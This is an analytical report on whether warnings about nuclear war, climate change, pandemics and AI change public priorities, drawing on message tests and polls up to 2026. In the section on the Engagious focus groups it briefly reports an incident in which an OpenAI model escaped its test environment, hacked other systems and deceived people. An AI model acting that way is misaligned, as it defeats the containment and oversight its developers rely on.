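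The studies disagree about whether the film made people feel powerless. Fiske concluded that it had essentially no effect on people's belief that they could influence decisions about war and peace. Schofield and Pavelchak found that this belief weakened, and that people also became less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war and less eager to survive one. Yet the same people, especially those who had watched, said they were more likely to take part in antinuclear activities. A frightening message can apparently leave people more discouraged but also more likely to tell an interviewer that they are willing to act.

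Research on teenagers suggests why campaigners should distinguish worry from despair. Powell describes a study of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984, in which Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman measured the two attitudes separately and found them uncorrelated. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would come through were less interested and felt more alienated. The study can't establish cause and effect.

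Fiske explains the lack of change in policy views by pointing out that support for a mutual freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise, and that the film did not address policy. But opposition to President Reagan's arms build-up had plenty of room to grow, and it didn't. Crossen and colleagues instead found a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Overpeck also cites a poll, reported in *Time*, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear defence policies after watching the film.

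Reagan's officials had quickly used the film to defend their own policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC right after the broadcast, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and argued that the United States kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. Television reporters also followed two families who already held firm opinions. The one that favoured deterrence called the film propaganda, and the one that favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face to the complacent.

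Both sides of the nuclear arms debate agreed that nuclear war would be horrible but disagreed about whether more missiles or fewer would prevent it, and a film about burning cities couldn't settle that. Warnings about AI leave a similar question open, since someone who comes to fear superintelligence may want a worldwide ban or may want their own country to build it first. MIRI and ControlAI avoid some of this ambiguity by pairing their warnings with a specific demand.

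### What people did with facts about nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had introduced the public to nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block most sunlight, freeze crops and threaten humanity's survival. Sagan published the article before the scientific paper appeared and hired a public relations firm to promote the idea.

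Forty years later, a small minority still remembered much of what the campaign had taught about nuclear winter. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, asked Britons and Americans how much they knew about it and where they had learned it. Only 5% of Britons and 9% of Americans claimed substantial knowledge from the 1980s. Fewer still claimed it from recent films and news coverage (3% and 8%) or from recent academic studies (2% and 5%).

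Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also ran an experiment on 3,000 people from an online panel, half in each country. Half spent a minute viewing two graphics about nuclear winter, based on a 2022 estimate that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. The other half saw no graphics. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia detonates three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

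| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Saw no graphics | Saw the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (750 people per group) | 157 (21%) | 135 (18%) |
| United States (750 people per group) | 158 (21%) | 131 (17%) |
| British Conservative voters | 33% | 22% |
| US Democratic voters | 25% | 16% |

Neither country's difference is statistically significant on its own, although Ingram describes the results as significant. If the graphics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time in Britain and 8% of the time in the United States. For the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%, so the graphics probably reduced support for retaliation by around three percentage points.

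Ingram stresses the larger falls in support among voters for the two parties then in government. In the United States, Democrats account for the whole effect. The number of Democrats who supported a strike fell from 96 to 66, while the number among all other Americans rose from 62 to 65. Nobody had a strong reason to expect this beforehand, and results that appear in only one subgroup often fail to replicate.

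World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises experiments from 2018 in which vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city made Americans less likely to support using them. An explicit warning of retaliation had the same effect.

These results are more encouraging than the studies of *The Day After*, probably because of what the researchers asked. The graphics showed a famine that a nuclear strike would help to cause, so they gave people a direct reason to oppose the policy, unlike the corrections about crime and immigration. For AI, the closest parallel would be to show people what might follow from one decision, such as letting a company deploy a system it can't control. But Ingram measured opinions immediately afterwards and did not ask how nuclear war compares with other problems. People could turn against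 retaliation without wanting government to spend more time on nuclear risk.

### Climate films and the scientific consensus

The film most like *The Day After* was *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans around its release for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). People who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than people who hadn't, but only about a tenth of adults had seen it, and he found no clear shift in national opinion.

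Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* followed in 2006. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that it increased viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to reduce emissions, but this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen used sales records instead of surveys. He found that in the two months after the film's release, people living within ten miles of a cinema that showed it bought about 50% more voluntary carbon offsets (payments to cancel out one's own emissions). There was little evidence that the people it had persuaded bought offsets again a year later.

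Other campaigners hoped that publicizing one fact would be enough. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed that a person's belief about how far climate scientists agree is a "gateway belief". In their model, someone who hears that 97% of these scientists think humans are causing climate change becomes surer of it herself, then more worried, then more supportive of action. AI campaigners assume a similar sequence.

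The experiment by van der Linden's team raised people's estimates of the consensus by a wide margin. The law professor Dan Kahan objected that people who read the message barely differed from the control group in their support for action. Correlations between those estimates, other beliefs and support for action don't show that the message increased support. A larger test in 27 countries, published by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues in 2024, largely supports his objection. The message corrected people's estimates and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

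A consensus message was also one of 11 approaches that Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024). They tested 59,440 people in 63 countries on four outcomes, and a different approach came first on each of the three that improved:

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3% |
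| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Doing a tedious task to have trees planted | None | None |

The effects occurred mainly among people who weren't sceptical about climate change, and several approaches reduced the effort people put into the task. The third row may matter most to campaigners, because an alarming message can spread widely, and a campaigner who counts shares could easily mistake this for a change in what people want government to do.

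After decades of such campaigns, many Americans expect severe damage from climate change, but hardly any name it as the country's main problem when Gallup asks. In YouGov's December 2025 survey of 1,126 US adult citizens, 58% thought climate change was likely to cause serious damage to the global economy, and 47% expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime. Yet 16% thought it would do them a large amount of personal harm in the next 50 years, while 41% thought it would do that much harm to the world.

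The averages also combine very different views from the two parties. Among Democrats, 82% thought serious economic damage was likely, compared with 29% of Republicans. The Republican figure had been 48% seven months earlier. The May survey asked about a somewhat different set of outcomes, which might explain part of the drop, but a 19-point fall is too large to be due to chance. Belief in a danger can evidently weaken quickly in one party even when the scientific evidence hasn't changed.

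AI campaigners start from a better position in this respect, since Republicans and Democrats currently differ much less about AI. They can't assume this will last. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, supporters of the other may begin to judge the danger by who is warning about it.

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Experts had warned about pandemics for years before 2020. In a widely viewed 2015 talk, Bill Gates argued that a virus was more likely than a war to kill over ten million people in the coming decades. Surveys only partly support the remark by Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that the public had not noticed the danger before COVID-19. In 2017, Friedman's respondents ranked pandemics 37th out of 100 risks for federal spending, above most of the everyday dangers on his list. In 2016, about 73% of Britons wanted their government to have contingency plans for a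 pandemic.

YouGov asked Britons the same questions in 2016 and January 2022, so comparing the answers can show what two years of mass illness and lockdowns changed.

| Threat | Likely cause of extinction, 2016 | 2022 | Want government plans, 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | 73% | 84% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 75% | 81% |
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 76% | 79% |

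COVID-19 hardly affected the share of people who thought a pandemic could end humanity, which rose three points, within the margin of error. The share who thought the same of climate change rose much more, though no single disaster caused that rise. When YouGov asked how the pandemic had affected people's confidence in humanity's survival, almost half said it was unchanged, 25% said it had fallen and 19% said it had risen.

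Support for planning responded more. It rose 11 points for pandemics, moving them from third place to first, although part of that gain reflects a general rise, because support also rose for the other two threats. The gain seems to have lasted at least into 2023, when support was still above 80%. But as with AI, people can want a plan for pandemics without putting it ahead of hospitals or schools.

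When people had to name one problem, the rise was far steeper but didn't last. In April 2020, more than four in ten Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By 2026 hardly anyone named disease. Public attention seems to have faded with the emergency, even though another pandemic remains possible. A serious AI accident might push AI up the list in the same way, and campaigners would then have limited time to turn that attention into law.

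In the same British surveys, the share of people who wanted government plans for robots or AI rose from 27% to 43% between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. This was the largest increase for any threat, though AI had more room to rise than pandemics did. Opinion moved without a catastrophe, presumably because people kept hearing about the technology. The surveys can't separate the effect of campaigners from that of ordinary news about AI products.

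### Can organised minorities succeed without the average voter?

A campaigner could accept all of this and still argue that the average voter's ranking matters little. Politicians respond to donors, experts, party activists and anyone who might make them lose a close election, so a campaign could succeed by mobilising a committed minority while everyone else keeps worrying about prices. The nuclear freeze movement is a good test of this argument because its organisation grew while public opinion stayed level.

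The freeze movement's formal results were modest. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes it as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. In 1984 Reagan won a landslide against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The two superpowers never negotiated one. Media coverage dropped sharply after 1983, and the movement faded later in the decade.

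The movement had more influence inside government. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." The national security adviser Robert McFarlane told Wittner that he had led a group from several departments that campaigned against it, partly because it might affect the 1984 election. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Activists also lobbied Congress, and Cortright credits them with helping to reduce funding for the MX missile and, later, to cut off money for nuclear tests.

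Scholars disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for the disarmament that followed. Wittner calls it an important victory and argues that the movement also influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who met its leaders frequently. The sociologist David Meyer, in Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026), connects the freeze with large Democratic gains in the 1982 elections and with Reagan's change of tone, but adds that Gorbachev made the agreements possible. The historian Henry Maar thinks the 1984 defeat damaged the campaign irreparably, but Cortright disputes this. *Efficacy of AI activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough estimates of protest's influence: 20–40% for Reagan's shift and 5–15% for the later treaties. Nobody can check these numbers, but the movement seems to deserve more credit for the change in rhetoric, which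 came quickly, than for the treaties, which needed a new Soviet leader.

The freeze therefore supports the campaigner's reply, because it shows that a movement can gain influence without changing the majority's view. But nuclear war was far more salient then than AI is now. In 1982, in the middle of a recession, about one American in six named nuclear war as the country's chief concern. In Gallup's 2026 polls, the category closest to AI never exceeded 1%. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a wide gap. Reagan's advisers had reason to fear that nuclear war would decide some people's votes, but few politicians have reason to fear that about AI.

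The freeze also had powerful allies. Nearly all the major religious bodies endorsed it, as did the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. The Democratic Party put it in its 1984 platform. *Efficacy of AI activism* says that a pause in AI development has few allies among political elites, and predicts that protests will do more to raise public awareness than to bring about a pause. But more than a thousand employees of the companies that AI campaigns want to restrain have publicly asked for a slowdown, an advantage the freeze lacked.

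A campaign that aims to build an activist minority also needs to know who joins. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than other Americans. The main difference was that activists thought about nuclear war every day, often for several minutes, and believed that citizens working together could prevent it. Most people shared their opinion but did nothing. Sagan's article in *Parade* may have done little to turn agreement into action. After describing the possible end of civilisation, he invited readers to write two letters, one to Reagan and one to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Powell remarks on how small this request was compared with the danger.

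Activism may make people feel effective, so Fiske's evidence doesn't prove that confidence comes first. If confidence does come first, someone like Ruth, who already thinks AI could kill more people than road accidents, hardly needs a more frightening film. She would be more likely to act if a campaigner showed her a law that changed because people like her asked for it.

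## What have tests of AI danger messages found?

Warnings about AI usually make people slightly more concerned about it, at least for a few minutes, and warnings about everyday harms seem to motivate people more than warnings about extinction. The evidence is weaker than campaigners on either side suggest, because many of the tests had no control group, few measured behaviour, and only one organisation asked people to rank AI against other causes of extinction before and after the message.

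### Extinction against jobs, children and the environment

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Using a method called maximum difference scaling, they showed each person 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. A message scores zero if people pick it as the most compelling about as often as they pick it as the least.

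Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second to last among the themes for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so random error is a minor problem. The small number of messages, only three per theme, is a bigger weakness. One message about mental health, in which an AI therapist leaves someone doubting what is real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than style.

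They say extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and have experienced nothing similar. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence for AI. The first explanation fits badly with their finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Lack of experience may explain more of the difference, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima.

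A theme can come last in this kind of test and still persuade people, because someone who found all four messages alarming would still have to call one the least compelling. Participants also didn't have to sign or write anything, so the test didn't measure political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the top-scoring theme, may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

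In a British trial, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and offered them a real petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that on an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to give 100 to the most motivating harm, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

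By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation. This is rare evidence of behaviour, but the figure combines all participants, so we can't tell from it whether those who read about extinction were less likely to sign. Social Change Lab had planned to measure behaviour from the start. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who take part in campaigns.

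Extinction came last in both tests, which is the strongest evidence that it motivates people less than other themes do. Jobs came first in the United States but well behind environmental harms in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so the two rankings could be compatible. The post's explanation is that people act on harms that are specific, local and possible to fight. It compares a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak evidence of which danger motivates people more, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march.

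Neither test measured whether people who respond to a message about everyday harms go on to support measures against loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability for developers, but they accept that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

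Some critics think warnings of extinction do damage. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, among others, argue that speculation about future AI diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three randomised experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

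Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about immediate harms and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction group's ratings differed from the control group's.

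| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible and did not make people dismiss present harms. If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi made many comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance, and after they adjusted for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant.

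Even the main effect is only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the third study used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after the adjustment.

The experiments address only part of the critics' charge, because much of the worry about distraction concerns journalists, legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money. A parliament can spend its only hearing on AI discussing extinction even if readers remain just as concerned about biased hiring software. Participants in the first study also answered questions about how important other societal issues were and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published analysis covers only capability, likelihood and impact.

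### Before and after an evening at Harvard

A live event allows much more time for persuasion than five headlines. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who is MIRI's president and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

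About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys with answers the organisers could match. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, the median respondent chose 40–60% beforehand and 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. The mean, which is a better guide to the size of the change, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

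Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row covers only two people, so it is hardly evidence that experts became less worried. The rest of the pattern is plausible, but the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who had just heard several new arguments might have concluded that they had known only "a little" before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

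The audience also rated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that AI risk should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Agreement had little room to grow because these people had chosen to attend an evening event about a book on extinction. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

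The survey was anonymous, but there was no comparison group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second, and those who left unconvinced may have been less inclined to fill in the second one. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The results show that an interested audience can become more convinced in about an hour, but not how people who would never attend would respond.

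### When a real incident replaced the warnings

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a political research firm tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. The script began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe and then to regulation.

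In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, stopped treating the future dangers as implausible, and many were horrified.

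This suggests that a concrete event can persuade people when expert authority can't, at least among conservatives. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. It also said that AI is dehumanising instead of saying that it makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them. Engagious reports no sample size or scores, and people in a focus group can influence one another. It would take a randomised comparison of the two scripts to show how much the incident itself mattered.

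Participants in the first round also supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This matters for the theory behind awareness campaigns, because worry evidently isn't necessary for people to support rules. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific measures, while some liberals doubted that government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

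### Written arguments and their counterarguments

Earlier tests give further reasons to be cautious about expert warnings. AI Impacts, a research group, polled about 570 people for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), 500 of them in the main survey. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, before and after reading one short argument. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which the researchers introduced as a reason to fear AI although its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

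In the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate that the chance of extinction is around 5%, and a reader commenting on the results suggested that this figure lowered participants' own estimates. That is plausible, since the median participant had started at 11%. A campaign that cites experts to show that the danger is real may accidentally lead some people to think it is smaller than they had thought.

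The music argument was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. People's opinion of an argument seems to be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, which is a problem for any test that asks them which messages they find compelling, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

In its first small poll, AI Impacts had also listed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. They didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed to the change. The result still matters because voters will hear replies from AI companies and sceptical scientists. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares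 was there to answer them.

Wilson's pilot study looks far more encouraging, but it asked people whether a text had changed their concern, whereas AI Impacts compared two separate estimates. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risks, which took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants could easily say the text had made a difference even if it hadn't, particularly the 20 who were Wilson's friends and family.

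Wilson also cites an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. That statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it doesn't show how far people's concern moved. The differences between the texts could be due to chance. A story about humans gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally did worst. Another test, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, used stories that researchers had drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. It too suggests that vivid stories may raise concern, particularly if they give the danger a human face.

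Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes one of the oldest experiments, which is still among the best designed. In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander assigned more than 3,000 of his readers to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, asked whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays had a larger effect than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another.

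Alexander questioned his readers again a month later, which hardly any other researcher in this field has done. About two-thirds of the effect remained, roughly a third of a point. But more than a third of the participants didn't return, and those who did were regular readers of a blog whose author had written one of the essays. About 60% had already known a fair amount about the debate. Unlike at Harvard, people who knew only a little were not clearly easier to persuade.

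### Setting AI against other hazards

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the only tests here that required people to rank AI against other hazards. The first, which it summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, had 500 American and Dutch participants, split into ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then made the list again. The researchers counted someone's awareness as increased if they added AI to the list or moved it up.

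By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the survey, and in 40% on average. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans. Awareness rose in about 30% of people who saw items from Fox News and in 52% of those who saw one from The Economist. The researchers suggest that trusted outlets persuade more people. That may be true, but the gap has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and the items also differed in content. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

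Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article calling for a shutdown of AI development raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, the most of the seven messages tested. A blunt warning can apparently change beliefs even if extinction is a poor theme for getting people to act. MIRI and its critics may therefore both be right, MIRI about changing beliefs and its critics about prompting action.

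The ranking results are much weaker evidence than they seem. People who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what could cause extinction, so the second list partly measures whether they remember the video. No group watched a video about something else for comparison. A film about asteroids might have moved asteroids up the list just as far.

| Test | Comparison group | Step measured | AI ranked against other hazards |
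|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None | Action, as people predicted it | No |
| Social Change Lab | Readers of texts about other AI harms | Action, including a real petition | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who read no headlines | Belief | No |
| Kestin and Soares | None | Belief, and agreement that AI is a priority | No |
| Engagious | None | Belief and support for rules | No |
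| AI Impacts | Readers of the music argument | Belief | No |
| Wilson | None | Worry and support for rules | No |
| Slate Star Codex | Readers of an unrelated essay | Belief and worry | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | None | Belief and worry | Yes, as causes of extinction |

None of these tests measured the fourth step in the chain, which is whether people would give AI higher priority at the expense of something else. Even the Observatory's participants ranked causes of extinction rather than uses of public money.

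The 2026 tests also used talks, texts and focus-group scripts, but campaigners spent much of their money that year on films and advertisements. To find out whether such films and advertisements change people's priorities, researchers could show *The AI Doc* to a random half of a representative sample and a documentary on another subject to the rest. A month later, they could ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between AI, nuclear war, pandemics and health care.

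## Have campaigns changed the ranking so far, and what else could?

More Americans now name AI as a possible cause of human extinction than in 2022, but no survey shows that campaigns are the reason. AI also remains far down the list of problems voters want solved. General concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Since then, Democrats have become more concerned and Republicans less. Only surveys that repeat a question can show such changes, and Our World in Data points out that such surveys are rare for AI.

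### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans four times to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of AI risk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology".

| Survey | Share naming AI | People, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 21 |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 |
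| April 2024 | 15% | 45 |
| Latest | 24% | 72 |

The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, though the step from 12% to 15% could easily be. A bigger worry is that the participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for money. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) leaves out all polls of self-selected volunteers because they can be badly wrong. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while a survey with randomly recruited participants found 3%. If Prolific's members were unusual in the same way each time, the trend would still be roughly right. But the membership may have changed since 2022; for example, more of them may now work with AI.

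The Observatory's report describes its method as rough and the 24% as not very meaningful by itself. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. According to the report, awareness is clearly rising, but a majority probably wouldn't yet back regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

One reader replied that if a quarter of the public names AI unprompted, the work of raising awareness is nearly done. That may be too optimistic, but if awareness has more than tripled and only about one voter in twenty puts AI among their top two issues, a lack of awareness may not be what keeps AI low in the ranking.

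### Worry about extinction fell before it rose

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) found 46% very or somewhat concerned among 20,810 adults. YouGov's figure for November was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 that used almost the same wording.

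Worry fell by about ten points while the Observatory's count of people naming AI rose slightly. People can become more familiar with a danger and less worried about it, which the five-step chain behind awareness campaigns doesn't allow for. The April 2023 figure may also have been unusually high because of the publicity around ChatGPT and the letter, which would make it a poor baseline for later campaigns.

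Worry then recovered, mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of concerned conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would lift the national figure by only about five points.

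### A jump in 2023, then a level average

Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The question is not about extinction, but Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and has repeated the question every year since 2021. The table's national and age figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Its party figures come from Roser and from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

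| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Democrats | 31% | | 46% | | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | | | 59% | | 50% | 49% |

The national figure rose 14 points from one survey to the next and has hardly changed in the three years since. The survey dates listed by Pew Research Center (2026) place the rise between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The 2021 wording was slightly different, but that can't explain a rise that came after 2022.

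Adults under 30 became much more concerned after 2023, while people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned. A good many people evidently changed their minds, even though the average in the first row stayed level.

### Campaigns and their rivals

A rise in concern during a campaign may have some other cause, and the AI campaigns have had plenty of competition.

| Period | Change in opinion | Campaigns | Other possible causes |
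|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Pew: concern up from 38% to 52% | Open letter in March, one-sentence statement in May | ChatGPT spreads, GPT-4 appears in March |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Quinnipiac: share expecting more harm than good up from 44% to 55% | MIRI's book in September, FLI's advertisements from February | Job fears, data centres, a new administration's AI policy, a lawsuit in August over a teenager's suicide |
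| March to September 2026 | Quinnipiac: 55% to 53% | *The AI Doc* in March, AI employees' letter in July, insiders' warnings in September | Hugging Face incident in summer, election campaign |

The 2023 jump is the best evidence that campaigns work, since the Future of Life Institute's letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement both came out during those eight months. But most Americans' first experience of a chatbot that could write essays came in the same period. The letter was news partly because ChatGPT had made people interested in AI, so it may be impossible, even in principle, to separate the two causes.

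Worry about jobs is a strong alternative explanation for the rise in concern about AI in 2025 and early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports an 11-point increase in people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025, with a 13-point rise among adults under 30. Concern has also grown most among adults under 30 in Pew's surveys, which job prospects could explain at least as well as extinction warnings.

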